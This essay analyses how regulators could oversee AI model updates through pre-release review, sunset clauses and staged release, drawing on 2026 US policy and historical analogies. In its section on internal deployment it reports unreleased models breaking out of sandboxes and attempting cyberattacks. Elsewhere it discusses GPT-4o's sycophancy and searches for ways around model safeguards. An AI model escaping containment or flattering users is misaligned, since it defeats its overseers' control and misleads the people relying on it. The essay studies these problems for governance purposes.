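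The 30-day window looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long the tests take. In May, ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* described leaked accounts of a draft that would have given the government access 90 days before a public launch, and cited a CNN report that some companies wanted 14 days instead. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable differences between the May draft and the signed order, which shortened the window and gave the Secretary of Commerce a consulting role.

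The public may have to wait longer than 30 days, because the window ends when trusted partners get the model. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that general release typically comes after the partners have had access.

The order does not require developers to delay a launch for review. They take part voluntarily, and the text states that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company could hand over a model on Monday and launch it on Thursday without breaking the order. The order also would not cover most changes to a model's values. An update that made an assistant help officials obtain tenants' names would not make it better at cyberattacks, so the benchmark would not detect it, however many people it harmed.

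The agencies had 60 days to write the detailed framework and met their deadline of 1 August. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had shown it to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

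A columnist at Semafor was less troubled by the secrecy. He thought the science of testing models was too immature for the government to have much to hide, and that the government might reasonably want a private head start on new cyber capabilities. This could justify keeping the tests secret, but it seems a weaker reason to hide the length of a review or the grounds for extending it. De Mooy notes that export rules for encryption and computing hardware have long had public thresholds, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified.

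The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on the developers for money, assess models first, but concedes that this would take more time and resources.

### The two-week wait for GPT-5.6

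The government had delayed one launch before the framework existed. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. According to Axios, the US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed, and its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview the next day.

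About 20 partners got the model, according to Quartz (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. The administration then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July.

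The preview lasted 13 days, but the review may have taken much longer. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic took its models offline on 12 June, which would mean the review took at least 27 days. Under the order, the government is supposed to have the model before the partners do, but officials were still evaluating this one while partners used it. De Mooy complains that the order doesn't define when the review period starts, when the government may extend it or what happens when it ends. Even with a firm 30-day limit, a company won't know when it may launch if it and the government can disagree by two weeks about the starting date.

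It is also unclear whether OpenAI really had a choice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. OpenAI had planned an open launch, and the request came two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. But OpenAI's cooperation began before that order, and Axios' source said the government intervened because of what GPT-5.6 could do.

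Whatever the government's motives in this case, the think tank has a wider worry that an official who can delay a launch without giving reasons could secretly demand changes to what a model tells people in exchange for approval. The review would then be a way to change the model's values without anyone outside being able to check the changes.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers. The administration's later measures relied mainly on companies policing themselves. In a one-page agreement of 29 September, six companies promised internal controls and outside audits (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). On 3 December, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026), they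 agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board-level review of compliance by 31 January 2027. These commitments don't require companies to wait for an outsider's approval before any launch.

Congress might go further. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. A group of business leaders wanted the government to have the power to halt deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

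### Which updates are big enough to review?

No reviewer can examine every change of wording, so the law needs to define a material change, meaning one large enough to require review under a stated test. Computing power is a tempting measure because developers can calculate it before training begins. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission used it to decide when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties under the AI Act. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

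Changing a model's values can take far less training than that threshold, and adding a line to the system prompt takes none. For a model trained with 10^25 arithmetic operations, the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, the one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Fine-tuning a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 million tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^18 operations, roughly 550,000 times fewer than the threshold.

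The Commission designed the test to decide which company is responsible for a modified model. The original developer keeps its duties when it updates its own model, however much computing power the update uses. But a reviewer who used the test to choose which updates to examine would miss nearly all the changes a developer can make in a day. De Mooy would keep computing power, or some measure of capability, as a first screen and add others, including how many people a model reaches and whether later training has materially changed it.

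A reviewer could instead compare how the old and new versions answer the same questions. To catch the series of 2% rises in deference that the quick reviewer missed in the earlier example, she should compare each update with the last fully reviewed version. The third update would then cross the 5% line, because three 2% rises compound to about 6.1%. The FDA similarly advises device makers to compare a changed device with the one it most recently cleared.

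Testing more kinds of behaviour catches more faults but also raises more false alarms. Suppose the reviewer tests 100 unrelated behaviours, and each test has a 1% chance of flagging a harmless update. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. She could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more small changes. Repeating the test that raised the alarm would help her tell whether it was false, but would take some extra days.

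A law could also require review whenever a company deliberately changes whom its model obeys, no matter how little the test scores change. This would cover a planned increase in deference to officials, but not accidents such as the restored instructions in Grok.

### A queue of updates

Suppose a developer submits an update every 14 days and each review takes 30 days. In a year the developer submits about 26 updates. A body that reviews one update at a time finishes about 12 and leaves 14 waiting. Each update waits 16 days longer than the one before it, so the 26th gets a decision 430 days after submission.

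| Reviews at one time | Finished in a year | Left waiting | Days until a decision on the 26th update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 12 | About 14 | 430 |
| 2 | About 24 | About 2 | 54 |
| 3 | All but those still in progress | 0 | 30 |

Three parallel reviews are enough to keep up, but by the time the body decides on one update, the developer has submitted two more, both probably built on the first. If the body refuses the first, the other two may contain the same fault, and the developer may have to rebuild them. The developer could avoid this by combining its changes into one update a month, but a fault would then be harder to trace to a particular change.

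Five developers working at this pace would submit about 130 updates a year and need 11 reviews running at once. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If the center spent its whole budget on these reviews, it would have about $77,000 for each. As of early November 2026, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

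A good screen would shorten the queue. A single reviewer can keep up with one developer if fewer than about 47% of updates need a full review. The set of 100 tests above would mistakenly flag 63% of harmless updates for full review, so she would still fall behind.

### What can anyone learn before release?

Even a well-staffed reviewer has to decide before the public has used the new version. David Collingridge described this sort of problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new and easy to change, people don't know enough about its effects to justify controlling it, and by the time they do, control has become expensive and slow. The same thing can happen with a single update. OpenAI's prepared tests and small trial mostly favoured the GPT-4o update, and the problem with it became clear only after a weekend of public use. A government reviewer who spent a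 month repeating those tests would probably have approved it.

But some expert testers had felt that something was off. With a month to spare, a reviewer could have followed up on their unease by having long conversations with the model about anger or self-doubt. More time might therefore have helped, if she had used it to look for something new. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct easily once they discover a mistake. That favours releasing a reversible change and watching it closely, although reversing the change does not help someone whose name an official already has.

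Waiting for clear evidence is also risky. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of the International Energy Agency, which predicted for more than a decade that solar growth would level off, while the industry kept growing at roughly 25% a year. Officials who expect the next model to resemble the last may make the same mistake and set up a review too late.

Competition can reduce the time testers have. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, the Financial Times (2025) reported that OpenAI had recently given some staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. These accounts come mostly from unnamed people at one company, so they don't show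 how much testing time has shrunk across the industry.

OpenAI has a point that automation can speed up some checks. Before previewing GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on a standard AI chip to search automatically for ways round the model's safeguards. Ten thousand such chips could do that work in about three days. Such a search is good at finding more examples of a known problem, but OpenAI would not have run one for sycophancy unless someone there had already thought of testing for it. People noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy partly because the model felt wrong to talk to, and that kind of judgement is difficult to speed up.

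A compulsory wait could protect testing time because no company would gain by skipping it, but a voluntary one may reduce it, since a developer that takes part can fall a month behind a rival that doesn't. According to a Politico report cited by Semafor, the White House planned to vet only top-tier products from US developers, so foreign companies and makers of cheaper models wouldn't have to wait either. Trevor Horwitz, a security executive quoted in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), thought larger AI companies could handle review timelines more easily than smaller ones.

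### Models that nobody has released

Review at release does not cover internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model before or without public release. Internal deployment has already caused serious harm. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the legal research organisation LawAI, describes unreleased models that broke out of sandboxes (sealed test environments) inside AI companies, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were among them. A 30-day review before release to trusted partners would have come too late to stop an attack that began during testing.

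Internal use of a model can also affect the values of later models. Developers use models to criticise and score the answers on which they train other models. If someone made a scoring model more favourable to officials, the models it helped train might become more deferential to officials too. A reviewer at release would see only the result, possibly several months after the original change.

Reviewing every internal version isn't practical, because training produces a long series of intermediate versions, many of which a developer may test. A regulator could more easily approve the conditions of use, such as which networks a model can reach and who can change its instructions. Three US agencies moved in this direction on 16 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, by publishing ten practices for preventing and handling incidents while companies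 train and evaluate AI agents. One is to assess the risks before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and to start only when the company's leadership is satisfied.

The practices are voluntary, and the company approves its own work. The practices also define an incident as an agent taking "uninstructed" actions, so an agent that followed an executive's order to favour certain officials would fall outside the definition. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI has called for mandatory incident reporting, the power to investigate serious cases and more visibility into internal deployments. Visibility would let a reviewer find out that a model was in use, but it wouldn't give her the power to delay it.

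### What waiting costs

Review also delays repairs. Suppose each good update prevents 500 harmful conversations a day, so a 30-day wait allows 15,000 more. A bad update causes 10,000 a day, as in the tenants' case, and lasts 14 days until the next one replaces it, causing 140,000 in total. Assume also that the reviewer catches every bad update, which is generous.

If 1 update in 50 is bad, delaying all 50 for review prevents 140,000 harmful conversations but allows 735,000 that the good updates would have prevented. If a screen can pick out a group in which 1 in 5 is bad, delaying five updates from that group prevents the same 140,000 but allows only 60,000. The harm prevented and the harm allowed are equal when about 1 update in 10 is bad. These figures count every harmful conversation equally, and a reviewer could reasonably accept a long delay to prevent a few very serious harms. But they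 suggest that reviewing every update could do more harm than good, even if the reviewers never made a mistake.

Urgent repairs need a faster process. Returning to a version that a reviewer has already approved shouldn't need a second review, unless someone has since found a serious fault in it. This rule would have let OpenAI roll back GPT-4o at once. A new repair is harder to exempt because it may have side effects. The safeguard that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June, for example, also blocked some harmless coding requests. France's eight-day procedure offers one compromise, but developers would be tempted to overuse it if they could decide for themselves what counts as an emergency.

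### When the reviewer runs out of time

If a review deadline passes without a decision, the law can allow the release or forbid it. American law does both. A company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, however long that takes. But it can begin testing a drug on people 30 days after filing its plans unless the FDA objects. Companies planning a large merger usually wait 30 days and can then merge, unless the government asks for more information, which extends the wait.

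The choice of default matters most when the reviewer is short of staff. With one reviewer, an update every 14 days and refusal by default, the queue grows until the 26th update waits 430 days. With release by default after 30 days, no update waits longer than that. But if the reviewer takes the updates in order and drops each one when its time expires, she spends 30 days on the first and only 14 on each one after that. Short staffing therefore delays the developer under refusal by default, while under release by default it exposes the public to updates that have had less review.

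Each default can also be abused. A developer that knows it can launch on day 31 may submit updates in bulk or answer the reviewer's questions slowly. A government that can block a launch by doing nothing never has to give a reason, and a court would have no decision to examine. De Mooy prefers a fixed maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless officials named a legal power to restrict it for longer and stated their grounds. The Center for American Progress accepts that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict models, but wants it paired with disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

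Release by default seems right for most value changes, since a developer can usually withdraw an update. To discourage stalling, the law could pause the review period while the developer owed the reviewer an answer. Refusal by default makes more sense for the few changes that could cause irreversible harm or weaken the people meant to correct them. An update that made the assistant more concise would go out on day 31 even if the reviewer hadn't reached it, while a new version of the assistant that sorts the tribunal's complaints would stay on hold until someone had checked that complaints about its developer still got through.

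## Can expiry dates restore the time a check needs?

A law with a sunset clause can take effect at once, but it ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Most laws stay in force until the legislature repeals them, so opponents have to find the votes. A sunset clause shifts that burden to the law's supporters.

An expiry date can change who wins. In the imaginary legislature of 100 members, the president kept his order in place with only 35 supporters because his opponents could not override his veto. If the order expired after a year and the old policy returned, he would need 51 votes to keep it and would be 16 short. Gersen (2007) reports in *Temporary Legislation* that Elbridge Gerry made a similar argument in the first US Congress, warning that without an expiry date, the president or a single chamber could keep a tax on imports in force by blocking its repeal. Congress gave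 the tax an expiry date.

### What would expire, and what would replace it?

Legislators could attach an expiry date to three different things.

| What expires | Invented example | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule about AI | A law requiring two weeks' notice of each update | The earlier law |
| An AI system's delegated authority | An assistant's power to sort a tribunal's complaints | Clerks, if the tribunal still employs any |
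| A set of values in a deployed model | An assistant's greater deference to officials | An earlier version, if someone has kept it ready |

A sunset clause on a rule that restrains developers favours the developers. They could end the notice law by delaying the renewal vote until the law lapsed, without having to persuade a majority that it was bad. Legislators who worry about fast-moving developers therefore have more reason to put expiry dates on powers than on safeguards.

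Values are the hardest of the three to replace. A developer can delete one line of a system prompt, much as a legislature can let one section of a statute lapse. But post-training adjusts many numbers inside a model together, so the developer cannot remove only the deference to officials. It would have to restore a whole earlier version, losing a year's improvements and security fixes, or train a new one. It could keep a fallback ready by regularly adding fixes to the last version a reviewer approved, but it would have to test each time that the fixes had not changed the model's values.

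The quality of the fallback also affects the decision to renew. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models this decision and concludes that renewal depends on the permanent policy that would return, and on whether certain key legislators could accept that policy, rather than on the temporary policy itself. If the only alternative to a faulty assistant is one that nobody has repaired for a year, a reviewer may renew the faulty one. A developer that wanted its assistant renewed could neglect the fallback.

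### The case for deciding twice

The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, an early sunset clause that Hamilton defended in *The Federalist 26*. He thought it would force legislators to vote openly on whether to keep an army and give the opposition regular chances to warn the public. One bad majority could pass a permanent law, but building a dangerously large army under this rule would take "a continued conspiracy". Gersen finds this plausible but unproven, because legislators may pass temporary laws more readily and examine them less carefully at renewal.

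Gersen's own case for temporary laws is mainly about information. Legislators usually know more when they vote a second time, and public panic after a disaster may have faded. They can also punish a lobbyist who misled them the first time. Gersen compares this to venture capital, where investors pay a new company in stages and can stop if it disappoints. By the same logic, a developer that described an update as a change of tone would be more careful if the same reviewer had to reconsider the update a year later, after seeing the complaints. The benefit is greatest when legislators are very uncertain at the start, as they often are about AI.

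But people may behave differently because they know a law is temporary. Gersen expects them to rush to use a benefit before it ends, and to avoid spending heavily on complying with a rule that may soon lapse. A developer facing a one-year testing requirement might hire a few temporary testers instead of building a proper laboratory. Legislators could then conclude that testing doesn't work.

Legislators sometimes pass a temporary law as an experiment, to learn from it. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás defends such laws against the complaint that they create uncertainty. She argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary if laws are to keep up with society and so provide certainty in the long run. But she warns in *Experimental regulations and regulatory sandboxes* (2021) that a badly designed experiment cannot show whether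 the rule caused the result, or whether the result would hold elsewhere. AI trials have a further difficulty, because the system can change during the trial. If a city tested an assistant in its benefits offices for a year while the developer updated it every fortnight, the city would have tested 26 or 27 versions, and might have used the last one for only a day.

A temporary law can have permanent effects. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2014) examines path dependence, in which a community stays with one pattern of behaviour because of where it started, although another would also be stable and might suit people better. For example, if every bar allows smoking, each owner may be reluctant to be the first to ban it. A temporary ban gives everyone a new starting point. When it ends, some bars will allow smoking again and others will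 not, and legislators will learn how many bars of each kind people want.

They tested the idea in Champaign, Illinois, which banned smoking in bars on 31 January 2007 and repealed the ban on 15 May. Of the 50 bars they observed after the repeal, 30 allowed smoking again and 20 (40%) did not. Some owners said they had come to prefer clean air or lower cleaning costs. But some said they stayed smoke-free because Illinois had already passed a statewide ban that would start the following January. The 40% figure therefore probably overstates the lasting effect of the city's ban.

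An AI's values could have good or bad effects that last after those values expire. If an assistant spent a year asking about the legal basis of officials' demands, users might learn to ask for themselves. If it spent the year helping officials obtain tenants' names, town halls might build their routines around requesting lists, and would still have the routines and the lists after its deference to officials expired.

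### A larger majority each time

A majority that passes a bad measure can usually renew it when it expires. In *The Emergency Constitution*, Ackerman (2004) tried to solve this problem for the emergency powers that governments take after terrorist attacks. He proposed making each renewal harder to pass than the last.

| Period | Approval needed |
|---|---|
| First week, or two weeks if the legislature is not in session | The executive alone |
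| Next two or three months | A simple majority of the legislature |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Next two months | 70% |
| Each two months after that | 80% |

Six to eight months after an attack, a little over a fifth of the legislators could therefore end the emergency. Ackerman expected the executive to use its powers more gently from the start, because it would soon need its opponents' votes. He also saw that it would be tempted to hide its mistakes from them, so he proposed giving opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all the documents.

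He contrasted this with Israel, which had been under a state of emergency since its creation and whose law let a simple majority of parliament renew it indefinitely, for up to a year at a time. He thought Poland's constitution went too far the other way, because it allowed only 90 days and a single extension of 60, even if the danger continued. Such a gap between law and reality, he thought, invited officials to break the law. Ackerman also acknowledged that officials may start using any formal system of emergency powers for middling crises.

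His scheme could work well for authority that a government gives to an AI system in a hurry. After a flood, for example, a ministry might let an AI system decide claims for emergency payments. To keep that arrangement into the following year, the ministry would need the support of 80% of the legislature. Otherwise, it would have to put people back in charge. The scheme is less useful for changes to an assistant's values. If the developer replaces an update after 14 days, the first week, in which the executive acts alone, is half the time the update is in use.

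### How often do legislatures refuse to renew?

The US Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, with about half of its surveillance powers due to expire at the end of 2005. Canada's Anti-terrorism Act, passed that December, also put a time limit on some investigative powers. According to Prospect, they would expire on Parliament's 15th sitting day after 31 December 2006 unless Parliament extended them.

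| Measure | Who had to act to continue it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of the PATRIOT Act's 16 expiring provisions | Congress | Congress made them permanent in 2006 |
| The other two, on roving wiretaps and business records | Congress | Nine extensions, two with substantial changes, before they lapsed in 2020 |
| Canada's powers of preventive arrest and investigative hearings | Parliament | The House of Commons refused in 2007, by 159 votes to 124, but Parliament restored similar powers in 2013 |
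| The US ban on certain assault weapons | Congress | It lapsed in 2004, after ten years |
| The US national emergency over Iran, declared in 1979 | The president | Presidents have renewed it every year |

These examples are too few to give a general rate of renewal. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) notes that there is little empirical work on temporary laws. Among Gersen's examples, Congress let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992 but made a credit for hiring certain workers permanent, despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring.

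The business-records power shows why Ackerman cared so much about information. From 2006 the government used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress renewed the power four times while the programme was secret from the public. After Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, exposed the programme in 2013, Congress used the next expiry date, in 2015, to end it. The deadline gave legislators who wanted reform some leverage, but only once they and the public knew what Congress was voting on. A renewal vote on an assistant's values would also mean little if the only description of those values came from the developer.

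Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. The president therefore decides whether to keep the emergency powers, and if he renews them, they continue unless Congress acts. Congress can pass a resolution to end the emergency, but the president can veto it. In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to build a wall on the Mexican border. Weitzman (2021) cites a poll in which 37% of Americans approved and 55% disapproved. The House voted to end the emergency that month and the Senate followed in March, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two thirds it needed. An expiry date that a developer could extend by itself would be just as weak.

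The War Powers Resolution of 1973 comes closer to a real deadline. A president who sends forces into hostilities has to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if a safe withdrawal takes longer, unless Congress authorises the operation. In 1999 US forces bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, and the Clinton administration argued that Congress had authorised the campaign by funding it. In 2011 the Obama administration continued operations in Libya past the deadline, arguing that they were too limited to count as "hostilities". A developer facing an expiry date could similarly argue that its update was too small to count as a material change.

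Longer expiry periods have disappointed too. Starting in 1976, about half the US states passed "sunset" laws, which would end government agencies unless a review found them worth keeping. Gersen says these laws quickly fell out of favour because the reviews were expensive and seemed to achieve little. The Mercatus Center (2015), a research centre at George Mason University, found that state sunset clauses typically run for four to twelve years. A developer that updates its assistant every 14 days would release roughly 100 to 300 versions in that time.

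### A one-year term and 26 updates

Even a one-year term is too long for the tenants' case. Suppose the update that made the assistant defer to officials had been set to expire after a year. If the next update had removed the fault, the harm would have stopped on day 14, and the expiry date would have ended a version nobody had used for 351 days. If every later update had kept the fault, there would have been 3.65 million harmful conversations by the first renewal.

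Expiry might not even stop the harm at that point. By day 365 the developer has released 26 more updates. If each has its own one-year term, the version in use is a day old and has 364 days left. The developer could keep the deference in each new version indefinitely without asking for a renewal. The term would therefore have to apply to the behaviour in whichever version it appeared, for example to any deference above the last level a reviewer approved.

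Shorter terms reduce the harm but increase the work. If the fault does harm in 10,000 conversations a day and the term lasts T days, it will harm 10,000 × T conversations before the first renewal, and reviewers will face about 365/T renewals a year. Halving the term therefore halves the harm and doubles the number of renewals. A 30-day term would allow 300,000 harmful conversations and require about 12 decisions a year. A seven-day term would allow only 70,000, but four terms would expire before a reviewer who needs 30 days per decision finished her first one.

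### Changes that build up slowly

Expiry dates are more useful when the daily harm is small and reversible, and the main danger is that people get used to the change. For example, if 26 updates each raised an assistant's deference by 2%, an annual renewal would make the developer defend the whole rise at once. If the developer couldn't, the assistant would return to last year's level.

*A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* distinguishes clauses that end a law on a fixed date from those that end it when a condition is met. A conditional clause could end the developer's permission for the new behaviour three months after deference first rose 5% above the last approved level. If each update raised deference by 2% and the first came on day 14, the third would pass that threshold on about day 42, and the permission would end in the fifth month instead of the twelfth. But someone independent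 would have to measure the deference, because the developer would benefit from reporting a rise just below 5%.

Expiry dates also suit authority that grows a little at a time. A ministry might first let an AI system draft letters to people claiming disability benefits, then recommend decisions, then make the easy ones, and eventually make them all. Each step looks small, but a yearly vote on whether to renew the whole arrangement would give legislators a chance to notice how much authority the system had gained. They could realistically refuse only if the ministry still employed enough caseworkers to take over, because otherwise thousands of people would be left waiting for their money.

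For some kinds of delegated authority, a machine can enforce the expiry date. Computer systems commonly issue credentials that stop working after an hour or a day. If the secretary's agent had permission to send email only until the evening, it would have to ask her again the next morning, and if she ignored the request, it would send nothing. The machine can enforce this limit as fast as the agent acts, without a tribunal. This limits how long a mistaken permission lasts. However, the agent could still send the membership list in its first hour, and a person who gets such a request every day may approve it without reading it.

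### The return of GPT-4o

Users can make an expiry date hard to enforce. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the older model, and others said losing it was like losing a friend. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could keep using GPT-4o, and it soon returned for them. He later promised plenty of notice before any future retirement.

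OpenAI had withdrawn the model voluntarily and gave in to protests within about a day. A public body that tried to enforce an expiry date might face the same protests, with the developer supporting them. The people most attached to a flattering assistant could also be the ones it harms most, and they would have good reason to write to their legislators before a renewal vote. The tenants whose names had reached a town official would probably not write, because they wouldn't know that this had happened.

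However, the August protests were partly about the lack of warning and GPT-5's early faults, so they don't prove that people would resist every withdrawal. OpenAI tried again on 29 January 2026, when it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time it kept to the date despite further protests. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though on a service as large as ChatGPT that could be several hundred thousand people. It had also given newer models settings for warmth and tone. Two weeks is arguably short notice, but users had had six months to try the alternatives. To make an expiry date work, a legislature could similarly require the developer to offer the fallback alongside the current version for some months beforehand.

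### The cost of deciding again

Expiry dates can also make rules unstable and invite repeated lobbying. Gersen calculates what a law is worth to the people it benefits. If it is worth v each year, and they value each later year at a fraction δ of the one before, a permanent law is worth v/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, a rule worth $1 million a year to a developer is worth $10 million if it is permanent and $1 million if it lasts one year. The developer should therefore pay less for a one-year rule, but it has to lobby again every year. Gersen notes that a series of short deals may bring legislators more in total than one long deal. A large developer can keep lobbyists employed between votes, which a tenants' federation probably can't afford.

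Kysar (2011) doubts that sunset clauses usually give legislators better information or more flexibility, and thinks their supporters understate the drawbacks. She argues that legislators who don't yet understand a problem are also unlikely to know how long the law should last. Yin (2009), in *Temporary-Effect Legislation, Political Accountability, and Fiscal Restraint*, favors temporary tax laws. He argues that they make politicians more accountable because Congress, under its procedures, counts the full cost of a temporary law but not of a permanent one. His argument depends on budget costs, and an AI system's values have no comparable cost to count.

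An expiry date may also help a bad measure pass. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022), a British body that supports parliaments abroad, observes that sunset clauses can ease the passage of controversial laws by reassuring critics that the laws won't be permanent. It considers the clauses an effective safeguard only if legislators draft them well and review the law properly before renewing it. In the tenants' case, a regulator might have approved the extra deference more readily because it was only for a year.

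When a set of values expires, the assistant's behaviour changes for everyone on the same day. A business that built a product on the current version would have to adapt it to the fallback. If the fallback refused some requests that the current version handled safely, or had an unrepaired security fault, the expiry would cause harm on the same scale as a bad update. A reviewer would therefore need to test the fallback before the expiry date, even if nobody asked for a renewal.

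## Can slower or staged release restore it?

A slower release can reduce the harm an update causes in its first weeks, which an expiry date can't do. It may also give someone time to spot a fault before most people encounter it. But people use "slowing down" to mean at least four different measures.

| What slows down | What carries on | Who gains time |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release: one version goes to successively larger groups | The old version, for everyone else | The developer, and any outside testers it lets in |
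| A minimum interval between value changes | The current version, including its faults | A court or reviewer |
| A pause in training | Products already on sale, and edits to their prompts | The developer's safety and security staff |
| A slower pace for the whole industry | Everything, but with longer gaps between generations of models | Legislatures |

A pause in training does little to help a court, because users keep the assistant they already have. A slower industry would ease the pacing problem by giving a legislature more time to write a good law before the technology changed. But a developer that built new base models half as often could still update its assistant every 14 days.

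A minimum interval is the only one of the four designed to help a slow tribunal. If a law allowed one value change every 180 days, the tribunal in the tenants' case would rule on a version people were still using. But a fault that the next update might have removed on day 14 could last until day 180 and cause 1.8 million harmful conversations instead of 140,000, so the law would need an exception for repairs.

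### From GPT-2 to Astra

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it feared people would use to mass-produce misleading text. It published the smallest of four sizes in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, researchers at several universities studied how convincing people found the text and whether software could detect it. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

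OpenAI and the academics used those nine months, but no government had the power to block the final release. The delay also depended on nobody else releasing an equivalent model. In August, two graduate students published their own version of the full model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

By 2026, developers were staging releases by customer instead of by model size. Anthropic at first restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, to selected organisations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

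OpenAI also staged the release of GPT-6 Astra by ability. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out "critical" hacking skills in the model, and it paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model would be available soon, but that its most advanced hacking abilities would go first to a small group of testers and then to people who defend computer systems.

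OpenAI used the time to improve its safeguards. In the company's own test of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models differ in many ways, so the delay may explain only part of the improvement.

Public bodies also used some of the time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra before release. As with the limited preview of GPT-5.6, officials could test the model and raise concerns, but no statute made the company wait for their approval. The officials were looking for hacking skills and the selected partners wanted a tool for finding security flaws, so neither group had much reason to check how the model treated a list of tenants.

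Restricted release also has a political drawback. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that limiting powerful models to "a chosen few" was not a good strategy, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026). The extra time it provides may be short. In a cybersecurity plan, OpenAI predicted that advanced hacking skills would not stay within a few American companies for long, because techniques spread and competitors adapt.

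### What a 1% release can find

Suppose the developer in the tenants' case had first used its update in only 1% of conversations, or 1 million a day. The fault would have affected 100 conversations a day instead of 10,000. The trial would have reached 30,000 conversations in about 43 minutes, enough for a 95% chance that the fault had occurred at least once.

But somebody still has to recognise the fault. If staff read 1,000 of the trial's conversations a day, they would have about a 75% chance of reading at least one harmful conversation within two weeks. If they recognised the fault in only half of the harmful conversations they read, the chance of finding it would fall to about 50%.

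The developer could count complaints instead. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 ordinarily leads to a complaint, and 1 in 10 of the people harmed by the fault complains. In the 1% trial, the fault adds 10 complaints a day to the usual 1,000. The daily total commonly varies by about 30, so the developer would need about 90 days to be confident the rise was real (three standard deviations above normal). If everyone had the new version, it would need less than one day.

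Either way, the fault would cause about 9,000 harmful conversations before the developer could be confident, because the test needs about 90 million conversations however quickly they arrive. A small trial therefore doesn't reduce the harm from a fault that shows up only in large totals. It does reduce the harm when discovery takes a fixed amount of time. If the update stayed at 1% until the tribunal ruled on day 180, it would cause 18,000 harmful conversations instead of 1.8 million.

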